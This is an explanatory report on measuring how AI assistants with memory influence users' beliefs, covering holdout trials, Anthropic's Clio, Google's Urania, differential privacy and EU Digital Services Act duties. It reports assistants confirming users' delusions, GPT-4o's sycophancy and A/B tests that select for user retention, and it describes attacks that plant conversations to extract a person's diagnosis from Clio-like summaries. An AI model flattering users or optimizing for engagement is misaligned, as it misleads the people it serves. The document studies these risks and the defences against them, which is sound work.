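Asking everyone for consent before assigning them to groups would leave out people who ignore such requests, and those people may react differently to memory. One compromise is to randomize who gets an ordinary launch without asking, then seek consent for the surveys and for any link to outside records. An independent ethics board should review the plan first, as one at Peking University did for the hospital experiment.

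Withholding memory also disadvantages people in the holdout, who have to keep repeating themselves and get less useful answers. The usual justification is that nobody yet knows whether the benefits outweigh the harms, but this argument becomes less convincing the longer a trial lasts. Randomizing when people get memory is fairer than a permanent holdout because everyone gets it in the end. The company can also exempt anyone who needs the feature, such as a person with a brain injury. A few exemptions would dilute the intention-to-treat effect only slightly.

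The harder problem is that a company could use better experiments to keep people talking to its assistant. The Decoder, summarizing *New York Times* reporting, wrote that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that a company that releases only the updates that raise retention is in effect training its model to retain users, because training also keeps only the changes that improve a score. The effect is probably weaker than that of actual training, because training makes a huge number of small adjustments and OpenAI released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. But each update combined many smaller changes that OpenAI had often tested separately, so the effect could accumulate.

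Companies will run engagement tests whether or not anyone audits their influence, so without these experiments they would mainly measure engagement. If the same tests also measured beliefs and wellbeing, companies would have a reason to reject an update that people enjoy but that harms them. But detailed data on which answers change minds would be valuable to a company that sells advertising, as OpenAI does on ChatGPT's cheaper plans. An outside team could hold the survey responses and give the company only the overall results, under a contract that forbids using them to train a model.

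## Summarizing private conversations in bulk

A company can look for signs of influence without running a trial, because it already has its users' conversations. But there are far too many for people to read, and reading them would invade users' privacy. Anthropic's solution is Clio, a system in which a model reads the conversations and researchers see only descriptions of large groups of them.

### From conversations to clusters

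Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out personal details. Software fills in simple facts, such as the number of messages.
2. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then groups similar answers into clusters.
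3. Clio drops any cluster that comes from too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without personal details.
5. A model checks every summary and removes clusters that still reveal private information.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. The researchers tested it on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it put 94% of them in the right category.

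That test covered only topics, whereas an audit of influence examines how the assistant behaved. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights, and its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against using the accuracy figures for questions about Claude's behaviour or a user's emotions. It also warns against using clusters to measure how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and the instructions for writing summaries favour naming harmful behaviour. Claude will find a problem in every conversation if asked for one in each. Anthropic recommends multiple-choice questions for counting, and any question about problems should allow the answer "nothing notable".

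Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR used the system, each writing questions for about 250,000 conversations. They first tried their questions on WildChat, the public collection of chats, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

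### Private details that get through

Clio protects privacy with instructions and filters, which provide no mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final clusters from 5,000 conversations, but later research shows that similar systems can leak it.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the summaries quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters with planted strings leaked at least one. Dropping clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and automatically deleting anything that looked like an identifier reduced the leaks to zero. However, the deletion software had patterns that matched the planted strings, so it would do worse on an identifying phrase like "the only vet in the village". Clio has the model paraphrase conversations instead of quoting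 them, which avoids the most obvious kind of leak.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether someone could expose a particular person by adding conversations to the data. They used invented medical chats and their own copy of Clio, not the live system. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they identified the person's disease in 39% of cases when the copy ran on Claude models. A model given the same facts but not Clio's output was right in 22% of cases. With another company's models, they extracted the disease in up to 65% of cases and were almost never wrong.

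Those tests used about 1,000 background conversations. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, the version running on Claude revealed the disease in only 2% of cases, but every answer the attackers extracted was correct. Clio's final automatic check does little to prevent this. In a separate test, it flagged none of 163 summaries that revealed a disease.

When the researchers reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on the attack's feasibility and listed protections it was exploring. In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic called planting conversations possible but far too difficult for the reward, partly because an attacker wouldn't know a study's question or dates in advance. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks with the pilot's results, and they could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply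 that this audit did not cover planted conversations, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances could know a study's design. The second point has some force, since a researcher who writes the question knows it in advance.

Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. This is safer but makes the results less useful for auditing influence. In Mehta's test, the defences cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The smallest clusters, where rare harms and small groups of users would show up, disappear first. Differential privacy could offer a stronger privacy guarantee, but it also reduces detail.

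### Splitting the results by memory

An auditor could learn much more about influence if a company split such results by whether memory was on, how long people had used the assistant, and what kind of users they were. For example, one multiple-choice question might be whether the assistant endorsed a user's false claim. If memory makes an assistant more agreeable, the share of "yes" answers should be higher with memory on.

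A sample as large as the pilot's could detect changes in fairly rare behaviour. Suppose the assistant endorses a false claim in 0.10% of conversations without memory and 0.13% with it. Comparing 250,000 conversations from each group would have a nearly 90% chance of detecting the increase. This assumes perfect labels and unrelated conversations. Some users contribute several conversations, so the real chance would be lower.

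The model that labels the conversations would also need to see the notes the assistant had read. Otherwise, an answer tailored to a remembered belief could look like an ordinary answer. Comparing conversations with and without memory would show an effect of memory only if the company had assigned memory at random.

Grouping conversations by how long each person has used the assistant could show whether it agrees with people more as its notes about them accumulate. But long-standing users liked the assistant enough to stay, so an auditor would need to follow the same accounts over time. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says Clio never analyzes any individual's behaviour. Each study in the pilot drew a new random sample, and Anthropic says it would have to revisit its privacy analysis before supporting research that follows people over time.

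Some user groups, such as speakers of a particular language, are easy to separate. Political groups are much harder, because the company usually doesn't know how its users vote and most of them never state a political opinion in a chat.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

The most relevant use of Clio so far is a January 2026 study of how Claude might distort people's beliefs and choices. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", each on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe.

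| Kind | What counts as severe |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life |

Severe reality distortion was the most common, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 a day.

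These ratings describe how a conversation could affect someone. The researchers also looked for signs that it had, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted. They found signs involving beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and signs involving actions in 0.018%.

The averages combine topics with very different rates. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for health, about 5% for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. If programmers started using Claude more, the overall rate would fall even if the rate within each topic stayed the same.

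When reality distortion occurred, Claude had usually confirmed a suspicion or a belief about themselves that users brought to the conversation, and they then built on that confirmation. In one cluster, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that people were persecuting the user. An audit that checked only for false claims the assistant volunteered would miss much of this.

#### An upward trend with several explanations

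Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations long enough to study a trend, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain the increase.

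The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, although the increase took several months. The people giving ratings may have changed. If better models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will leave a thumbs down about broken code, and personal conversations will become a larger share of the sample. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. The trend is worth investigating, but it is weak evidence that the models became more harmful.

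More worryingly, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Conversations with signs of regretted actions got a lower share. A company that relied on satisfaction scores would therefore tend to overlook people whose beliefs had been distorted, because they were pleased with the conversation.

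### Counting rare events

When a behaviour is rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. The classifier catches 95% of harmful conversations, a figure called its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations:

- 1,000 are harmful, and the classifier flags 950 of them
- 999,000 are harmless, and the classifier flags 9,990 of them

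Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or about 9%, are correct. The flagged rate is 1.094%, nearly 11 times the true rate. If the auditor knows both error rates, a simple formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.01094 − 0.01) ÷ (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

The formula fails when the error rates differ between groups. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% whether memory is on or off, but the false-alarm rate is 1.0% with memory off and 1.1% with it on. That could easily happen, because people explain less when their assistant remembers their situation, which leaves the classifier with less context. The flagged rate with memory on is then 1.194%. An auditor who applies the 1.0% false-alarm rate to both groups will get a corrected rate of 0.1% with memory off and 0.21% with it on, so memory will seem to double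 the harm even though it has no effect.

Measuring the error rates separately in each group solves this in principle but requires a very large number of human labels. If people label 10,000 harmless conversations, the estimate of a 1% false-alarm rate has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as the true rate in the example.

Checking a random sample of the flagged conversations is much more efficient. If people read 1,000 of the 10,940 flagged conversations and find about 87 correctly flagged, they can estimate that 950 of the flags are correct, with a standard error of roughly 100. They would still need another way to estimate how many cases the classifier missed. They would also have to read some of the most private conversations in the data, which Clio was designed to avoid.

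The disempowerment study labelled only 0.076% of conversations as severe reality distortion, so its false-alarm rate for that label must have been well below 1%. But even a rate of 0.038% would mean that half of the labelled cases were mistakes. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that includes moderate cases the model called severe, so it doesn't show how many severe labels were wrong. They also found that the first filter kept almost 90% of the moderate and severe cases and missed the rest. They advise against treating their rates as precise.

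### What people ask about politics

Political conversations are less rare, but measuring them raises the same problem. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) used two models to classify users' messages in 4.30 million conversations from three public collections. About 3.9% of the conversations included political content, which covered government services and official forms as well as elections.

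People mostly wanted practical help. Of the political messages, 64.7% asked for information or an explanation, 13.0% involved writing, and 11.8% involved processing documents, while only 9.4% expressed an opinion or an argument. In WildChat, users took a position in 8.2% of political conversations, or about one in 370 of all conversations. An auditor who tried to infer users' politics from their messages would therefore have no evidence for most of them. The requests for information matter more for influence, since a slanted answer could affect someone who has not yet formed an opinion.

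Zu compared the classifier with human judgments of 3,000 messages. It caught 92.3% of the political messages but also flagged 20.7% of the others. Putting these error rates into the correction formula gives an impossible result:

(0.039 − 0.207) ÷ (0.923 − 0.207) = −0.23

The formula can be correct and still give a negative share of political conversations if the error rates don't fit the data. About 43% of the messages in the human check were political, so it was clearly not a random sample of ordinary use, and its other messages probably included many borderline cases. The error rates also apply to single messages, while the 3.9% is a share of whole conversations.

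The choice of conversations matters at least as much as the classifier. The share of political conversations was 3.3% in WildChat, whose users had agreed to the release of their chats, but 18.7% in a collection of conversations that people had chosen to share by link. Neither figure is a good estimate for private use.

Zu also compared conversations just before and after the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election for Donald Trump. Among political conversations by US users, the share in which the user took a position rose by 8.5 percentage points. There was no clear change in other countries. The study did not look at the assistant's replies, so it can't show whether they persuaded anyone. But the news can change what people say to an assistant within days, so a difference between logs from before and after a memory launch may not be due to memory.

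### Emotional use, in the logs and in a trial

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined automated analysis of conversations with surveys and a randomized trial. The researchers built 25 classifiers for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name, and ran them on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading the text. They concentrated on voice mode and compared very heavy users with a random sample of voice users.

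Unlike the disempowerment study, this one linked results to accounts, storing only the labels, so the researchers could follow about 6,000 heavy users for up to three months. Most of these users rarely or never triggered a given classifier, but for a small number, some cues appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over time, emotional cues held steady or declined for most users and rose for a small minority. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as a divorce or a new job, had caused the changes.

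Linking also let the researchers check the classifiers against what people reported. Among about 400 surveyed heavy users, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the emotional classifiers more often. The study also compared users with and without custom instructions and found no meaningful difference in emotional cues. This came close to testing personalization, but people choose for themselves whether to write such instructions, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

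*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the trial, which randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They were to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. Memory was available in every version, so the trial can't show what effect it has.

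People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it. In the logs, heavy users had also shown more signs of dependence. But participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum, so in both cases loneliness or dependence could have led to heavier use rather than the reverse.

Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time, but random assignment does not guarantee that these users were otherwise similar. The engaging voice itself led people to talk for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Someone who spent six minutes a day was therefore typical among users of the engaging voice but an unusually heavy user of text.

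Loneliness fell slightly across the trial as a whole. Fang and colleagues point out that the season or the holidays could explain the drop, because the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

### What the logs leave out

Conversation logs don't show what a user would have believed without the conversation. In the disempowerment study, some people told Claude that it had opened their eyes to a conspiracy. Such a message is good evidence that the belief grew during the chat. But the same person might have become just as convinced on a forum that week, or might have dropped the idea if nobody had answered. Collecting more conversations can't settle this, but a holdout group could at least show the assistant's average effect.

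Logs also omit most of what people do after a chat. Some users came back to tell Claude that they had sent a message it drafted and immediately regretted it. The count excludes anyone who regretted a message but never returned, and anyone who still doesn't realize that a belief is false. Sharma and colleagues therefore consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound, although false alarms would raise those figures. Subtler influence may leave no trace. Someone who reads a slanted answer about a tax and votes differently a month later looks the same in the log as someone who soon forgets the answer.

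## Formal privacy guarantees and what they cost an audit

Clio's privacy depends on a model following instructions, and attackers have extracted medical details from a copy of Clio. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result, whatever an attacker already knows. It requires adding random noise, which hardly affects statistics about large groups but can obscure statistics about small ones.

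### Limiting the effect of one person

Call the data on all of an assistant's users *D*, and the same data without one person *D′*. A procedure *M*, which involves some randomness, turns the data into a report. It satisfies differential privacy if, for every set of possible reports *S*,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[M(D′) in S]

The same must hold with *D* and *D′* swapped, and for every person the company could remove. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. Suppose an insurer would refuse someone after seeing certain reports, and the chance of such a report is 10% without that person's data. With ε = 1, including the data could raise that chance to at most 27%, because e<sup>1</sup> is about 2.7. Many systems also allow a small extra probability, δ (delta), often one in a million, which is roughly the chance that the guarantee fails.

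The simplest way to publish a count with ε-differential privacy is to add noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. If each person adds at most one to the count, a scale of 1/ε is enough. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, so with ε = 1 the published number of users who received a false claim would typically be off by only one or two.

### Why the unit has to be the user

Many systems protect each conversation separately, so *D* and *D′* differ by a single chat. For someone with 100 conversations, the combined guarantee weakens to 100 × ε. With ε = 1 the limit is e<sup>100</sup>, which is no protection. Memory makes this worse, because an assistant that has noted someone's illness may mention it in dozens of chats, and hiding one chat leaves it in the others.

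*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) protects whole users by capping what each can contribute. If nobody can add more than *B* to the totals, noise with a scale of B/ε is enough. With ε = 1, a cap of 50 conversations gives noise with a standard deviation of 71, and a cap of five gives 7. But the lower cap ignores most of what heavy users do, and they are the users an assistant has the most information about. Counting each user at most once keeps the noise low, but it treats someone misled once the same as someone misled every day.

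### The price of 52 weekly reports

Each release weakens the protection, because a reader can average several noisy counts to reduce the noise. The values of ε add up, so analysts treat the total as a budget. If an auditor allows ε = 1 for a year and publishes every week, each report gets ε = 1/52. The noise then has a scale of 52 and a standard deviation of 52 × √2, or about 74 users.

| Reports a year | Standard deviation of the noise | As a share of 100,000 users | As a share of 200 users |
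|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 74 users | 0.07 points | 37 points |
| 12 | 17 users | 0.02 points | 8.5 points |
| 4 | 5.7 users | 0.006 points | 2.8 points |
| 1 | 1.4 users | 0.001 points | 0.7 points |

The noise doesn't depend on the size of the group. In a weekly report on 200 people, a true share of 10% could easily come out as 47%, or as less than zero. An audit of memory also has to compare groups, and the difference between 200 users with memory on and 200 with it off would have a standard deviation of 52 percentage points.

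Reporting on many separate groups uses no extra privacy budget if each user belongs to only one. But a second breakdown of the same users, such as by age as well as by party, uses the budget again. With four breakdowns a week, the standard deviation rises from 74 to 294.

Even a group of 100,000 users is too small to reliably detect rare harms. Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion in 0.076% of Claude conversations. If the same share of users experienced it in a given week, the group would include 76 such users, which is about one standard deviation of the noise. If personalization did most of its harm to a small group, such as people prone to delusions, weekly reports would probably miss that harm.

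### Urania's private clusters

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's counterpart to Clio, which guarantees differential privacy. Like Clio, Urania first turns a summary of each conversation into numbers. A private clustering algorithm then publishes only approximate cluster centres, not which conversations belong to them. Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops any cluster whose noisy size is too small.

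For each remaining cluster, a model chooses up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords. Another model writes the cluster's description from these keywords alone, so it can't leak a conversation even if it fails to follow its instructions.

The keyword list can itself come from private conversations, provided that each word's noisy count exceeds a threshold. Under the paper's formula, if each user contributes one keyword and δ is one in a million per report, the threshold is 14 for a single report with ε = 1 and 477 for one of 52 weekly reports. A keyword from only 200 users would therefore almost never appear in the weekly reports.

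The table compares Urania's summaries with those from a simplified copy of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations. It shows how far their topics overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ε totals include the privacy budget used for cluster sizes and the keyword list.

| Total ε per conversation | Topic overlap |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.907 |
| 17 | 0.723 |
| 14 | 0.461 |
| 8 | 0.271 |
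| 5 | 0.078 |

Most topics had disappeared at ε = 5, which is still a weak guarantee, since e<sup>5</sup> is about 148. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest guarantee to 300 at the strongest. The descriptions also became vaguer. For example, when a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the copy of Clio classified the conversation as Russian language support, while Urania classified it as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

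An AI judge nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons. The preference is weak evidence of quality, because both systems' summaries averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a judge scored them separately. An auditor looking for a particular harm also needs specific descriptions more than tidy ones.

Google has since used Urania on a much larger scale. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) sorted 2.1 million Gemini conversations into roughly 800 clusters with a total ε of at most 0.04. That is a strong guarantee for one conversation, but for someone with 100 eligible conversations the combined limit is 4, which allows the probability of a given result to change by a factor of up to about 55 depending on whether that person's conversations are included.

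The study also shows the limits of auditing under such a guarantee. The researchers could not read conversations to check the model's labels, and they regard their results as a guide to direction and ranking rather than precise figures. They excluded clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. An audit of influence would also need to examine Gemini's responses and link conversations from the same person, but the researchers analyzed only what people asked for and could not tell whether two conversations came from the same person.

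### Stretching the budget

Much of Urania's loss came from its clustering algorithm, which placed many centres far from any conversations when the privacy budget was small. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) avoids this kind of clustering. Its system counts keywords privately, then uses a model to propose topics based on the common ones and sort the conversations into them. With a small budget, fewer keywords survive and the topics become broader, but they still make sense. If no keywords survive, the model proposes topics from general knowledge. An auditor should therefore check the noisy size of each topic, because a sensible-looking list may reflect the model's general knowledge rather than what users discussed.

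Merging ten groups of 200 people also reduces the weekly noise from 37 percentage points to 3.7, but it could hide opposite effects within the merged group. Publishing less often is usually better. Averaging 52 weekly counts leaves noise of about 10 users, while releasing the yearly average once leaves noise of only 1.4 users.

Better accounting also reduces the noise needed. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses a method based on Gaussian noise, which has to grow only with the square root of the number of releases. With a δ of one in a million for the whole year, this kind of accounting would reduce the standard deviation of the weekly noise from 74 to about 39.

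SHIP is designed for analysts who fix their questions in advance. It sorts conversations into categories that suit those questions, then publishes a table of synthetic rows whose totals roughly match the real ones. Anyone can query the table repeatedly without using more of the privacy budget, because the queries never touch the original data. On the WildChat collection with ε = 1, an AI agent correctly answered 63% of factual questions from SHIP's output, compared with 6% from Urania's. The test favored SHIP, since Urania is meant for open exploration. A budget ten times as large didn't improve SHIP's score, so noise was probably not the main source of its errors in a collection of more than 800,000 conversations.

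SHIP did badly at showing how conversations moved from one topic to the next. Even with ε = 10, the table contained too many short sequences and missed the long ones, because few conversations follow exactly the same path. Influence may depend on such sequences, for example when a user voices a suspicion, the assistant confirms it and the user builds on the confirmation. An auditor could instead define that pattern beforehand, have a model judge whether it occurs for each user, and count the users for whom it does.

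Fixed questions also make reports comparable. Razeghi notes that clusters learned from the data may not match from one analysis to the next, whereas an auditor can measure the same predefined concept every time. His system also checks the written report against the published numbers, because a model can state a comparison backwards without breaking any privacy guarantee.

The drawback of fixing questions in advance is that auditors can't include one about a problem they haven't thought of. OpenAI's release tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy in 2025 because none of them measured it. I would use most of the privacy budget on a short list of fixed questions and keep a little for an open search once or twice a year.

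### Sealed hardware

Differential privacy protects people from the readers of a report, but not from the company that holds the data. Readers also can't tell from the report whether the company added the noise. Google's solution uses trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that keep their memory encrypted even from the machine's operator and can prove which program is running inside. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, explain the process:

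1. A user's device encrypts the data and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it and their privacy settings.
2. A key service, which also runs in sealed hardware, gives the decryption keys only to those programs.
3. A small language model inside the sealed hardware classifies each upload.
4. Another program counts the categories and adds noise, and only the noisy totals leave the hardware.

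Before uploading anything, the device checks that a public log lists both the policy and the key service's software. Outsiders can compile the published source code and compare the result with the log. The key service also tracks how often programs have used the data. Erasing that record would destroy the decryption keys too, so the company can't reset the budget.

Google has used the system to learn what people record with its Recorder app, analyzing transcripts from users who had agreed to help improve the app. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes the guarantee as ε = 1 for each user. In the technical paper, however, the guarantee applies to each upload, which is the same as protecting each user only if each user sends a single upload.

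The design prevents Google's staff from reading the uploads or running a program the policy doesn't allow. Users still have to trust the chip maker and assume it isn't working with Google. They also have to trust that the hardware doesn't leak information through side channels, such as a program's running time or its pattern of memory reads. Someone has to inspect the published code, and nobody can verify that Google deletes the data on schedule.

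The policy fixes the privacy settings but not the question the language model answers about each upload, because the privacy guarantee holds whatever the question is. A regulator could therefore confirm that a figure was private without knowing whether the model had used the agreed definition of a slanted answer. Adding the prompt and the model to the policy would solve this. An auditor would also need a way to check that the input data is complete, which the hardware can't show. If a company left out its most troubling conversations, the result would be wrong but would still pass verification.

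When an assistant runs on a company's servers, sealing the analysis doesn't hide conversations the company already stores. The main value of sealing would be to prove to outsiders how the company produced its statistics.

### Adding up encrypted data

*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) explains that Google added another layer of protection in May 2026 because researchers regularly find new side channels in sealed hardware. In the new system, the server adds up encrypted messages without decrypting any of them.

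In a simplified example, three phones hold the values 1, 0 and 1, and the secret keys 40, 75 and 12. Each phone sends the sum of its value and its key, so the server receives 41, 75 and 13, which total 129. The keys total 127. If the server has only that total and not the individual keys, it can subtract 127 from 129 to find that the values sum to 2, but it can't determine which phones held a 1. Real keys are much larger random numbers, and the actual encryption is more complex.

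In Google's system, small committees of users' devices hold hints that help the server decrypt only the total, with noise already added. Each contributing device sends one message, whereas older methods required devices to stay online for several rounds. The whole process also runs inside sealed hardware, so a leak from the hardware alone would not expose anyone's data. Google plans to use the system first to measure how well SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect users from unwanted content, detects threats.

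Users still have to trust the software on their own phones and trust that committee members won't pool their hints to unlock individual messages. Someone also has to check that the server added the messages correctly. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) notes that Willow, an earlier single-message method from Google researchers, relies on an extra committee for this.

The method also limits what an audit can measure. The server can add up encrypted numbers, but it can't run a language model on encrypted conversations, so each conversation must be turned into a number before it is encrypted. A model on the user's phone could do this, but one small enough to run there may label subtle slant poorly. If the assistant's company does the labelling on its servers, it has to see the text.

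An audit that uses encryption still needs to add noise to its results. If one exact total includes Alice and another covers the same people without her, subtracting the second from the first reveals her value, however securely the server calculated both.

### Asking about sensitive beliefs

People may not want to tell a researcher, let alone an AI company, that they believe an election was rigged. Randomized response, a survey method from the 1960s, gives them deniability. Each person privately flips a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever they believe.

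Half of the answers are therefore truthful, and a quarter are random yeses:

share answering "yes" = 0.5 × true share + 0.25

If 400 of 1,000 people say yes, the estimated share of believers is (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5 = 30%. Each answer reveals little about the person who gave it, because believers say yes 75% of the time and non-believers 25%. The ratio between those rates is 3, so the method satisfies differential privacy with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Unlike the other methods, it doesn't require people to trust whoever collects the answers.

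This protection makes the audit's estimates much less precise. Among 1,000 people, the coin flips add noise with a standard deviation of about 27 people to the estimated number of believers. If a trusted party counted truthful answers and added noise afterwards, it could provide the same ε with a standard deviation of only 1.3 people. A trial would need about 38,000 people per group to detect that memory had raised the share of users holding a false belief from 30% to 32%, compared with about 8,400 with direct questions.

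The method also fails if people ignore the coin. If one in ten always says no to be safe, the share of yeses in the example falls from 40% to 36%, and the estimate from 30% to 22%. Asking the same person every month with new coin flips gradually reveals that person's true answer, because the values of ε add up here too. Randomized response therefore suits one or two very sensitive questions in a large survey. It is a poor choice if people would answer direct questions from an independent team honestly.

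### Joining a survey to the company's records

Researchers may know what people believe, while only the company knows whose memory was on or how slanted their answers were. To compare beliefs between groups, someone has to join the two sets of records. A cryptographic method called private join and compute can do this without either side seeing the other's data:

1. The company scrambles the email addresses of users with memory on, using a secret key, and sends them to the researchers in random order.
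2. The researchers scramble these again with their own key, shuffle them and send them back.
3. The researchers also send their participants' addresses, scrambled with their key, each with an encrypted survey answer.
4. The company scrambles those addresses with its key. An address that has been through both keys looks the same whichever came first, so the company can find the matches without recognizing anyone.
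5. The company adds up the matching answers while they are still encrypted, and the researchers decrypt only the total.

They then repeat the process for users with memory off. The company never learns anyone's answers, and the researchers never learn whose memory was on. As with Alice, an exact total could still expose someone if the two sides ran the join again without that person, so the company should add noise before returning each total.

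Privacy noise adds little error to a one-off study. Suppose a trial has 5,000 people per group, and 1,550 people hold a false belief in the group with memory on, compared with 1,450 in the group with it off. The difference is 2 percentage points. With ε = 1, the privacy noise adds an error of about 0.04 points to that difference, while the ordinary sampling error is 0.9 points. A strong guarantee is therefore much more practical for a trial that publishes a few averages once than for a weekly report on small groups.

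Sealed hardware could do the same job if both sides sent it encrypted records. It could also handle more complex analyses, such as adjusting for each person's opinion before the trial. Linking the records this way would require grouping uploads by an encrypted identifier, which Cheu and colleagues plan to let their system do. With either method, participants should consent to the link, and the researchers should report how many of them matched. People who use different email addresses for the survey and the assistant will drop out of the results, and neither side will be able to identify them.

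## What existing law lets regulators and researchers see

So far, outside researchers have measured an assistant's influence using volunteers, simulated users or data a company chose to share. EU law will soon give them a right to some of OpenAI's internal data. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which puts extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

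OpenAI has four months from notification to meet its duties, "i.e. by January 2027", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Two news reports give earlier dates. PPC Land gives the end of December, and Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* gives the end of November. Before the August decision, the only search engines in this category were Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, so the designation doesn't extend to Claude or the Gemini app.

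### What each duty could reveal

| Article of the DSA | What OpenAI must do | What it could reveal about personalized influence |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Assess the risks of its service every year, and before launching features likely to affect them critically | Whether OpenAI has studied memory's effect on elections, health or wellbeing |
| 35 | Take reasonable and effective measures against those risks | What OpenAI changed, and its evidence that the change worked |
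| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | Whether an outsider with internal access found the assessment adequate |
| 38 | Offer a version of its recommender systems that doesn't use profiling | What answers look like without personalization |
| 40(4) | Give vetted researchers internal data | What users saw, what the personalization drew on, and the results of product tests |
| 40(12) | Give researchers access to public data | Very little |
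| 42 | Publish reports on its risks, measures and audits | A public version of the findings, with confidential parts removed |

The risk assessment must cover elections, public health, fundamental rights, minors and mental wellbeing, among other things. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* notes that it must also consider how the company's data practices affect these risks, which is a natural place to discuss memory. But Article 34 doesn't prescribe a method or require a randomized trial, so OpenAI could describe the danger of slanted answers in a few paragraphs without estimating how slanted they are.

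OpenAI must keep the supporting documents for three years and hand them over if a regulator asks. So if it had run a memory holdout and relied on the results, the Commission could see them. Under Article 40, regulators can also require the company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them.

A new memory system might well need its own assessment before launch. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that AI products change through frequent model updates and new features, so companies may have to assess them more continuously than older services. But the rule depends on the company recognizing in advance that a change is important. OpenAI didn't foresee the effects of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so it might have launched the update without an assessment even if the rule had applied.

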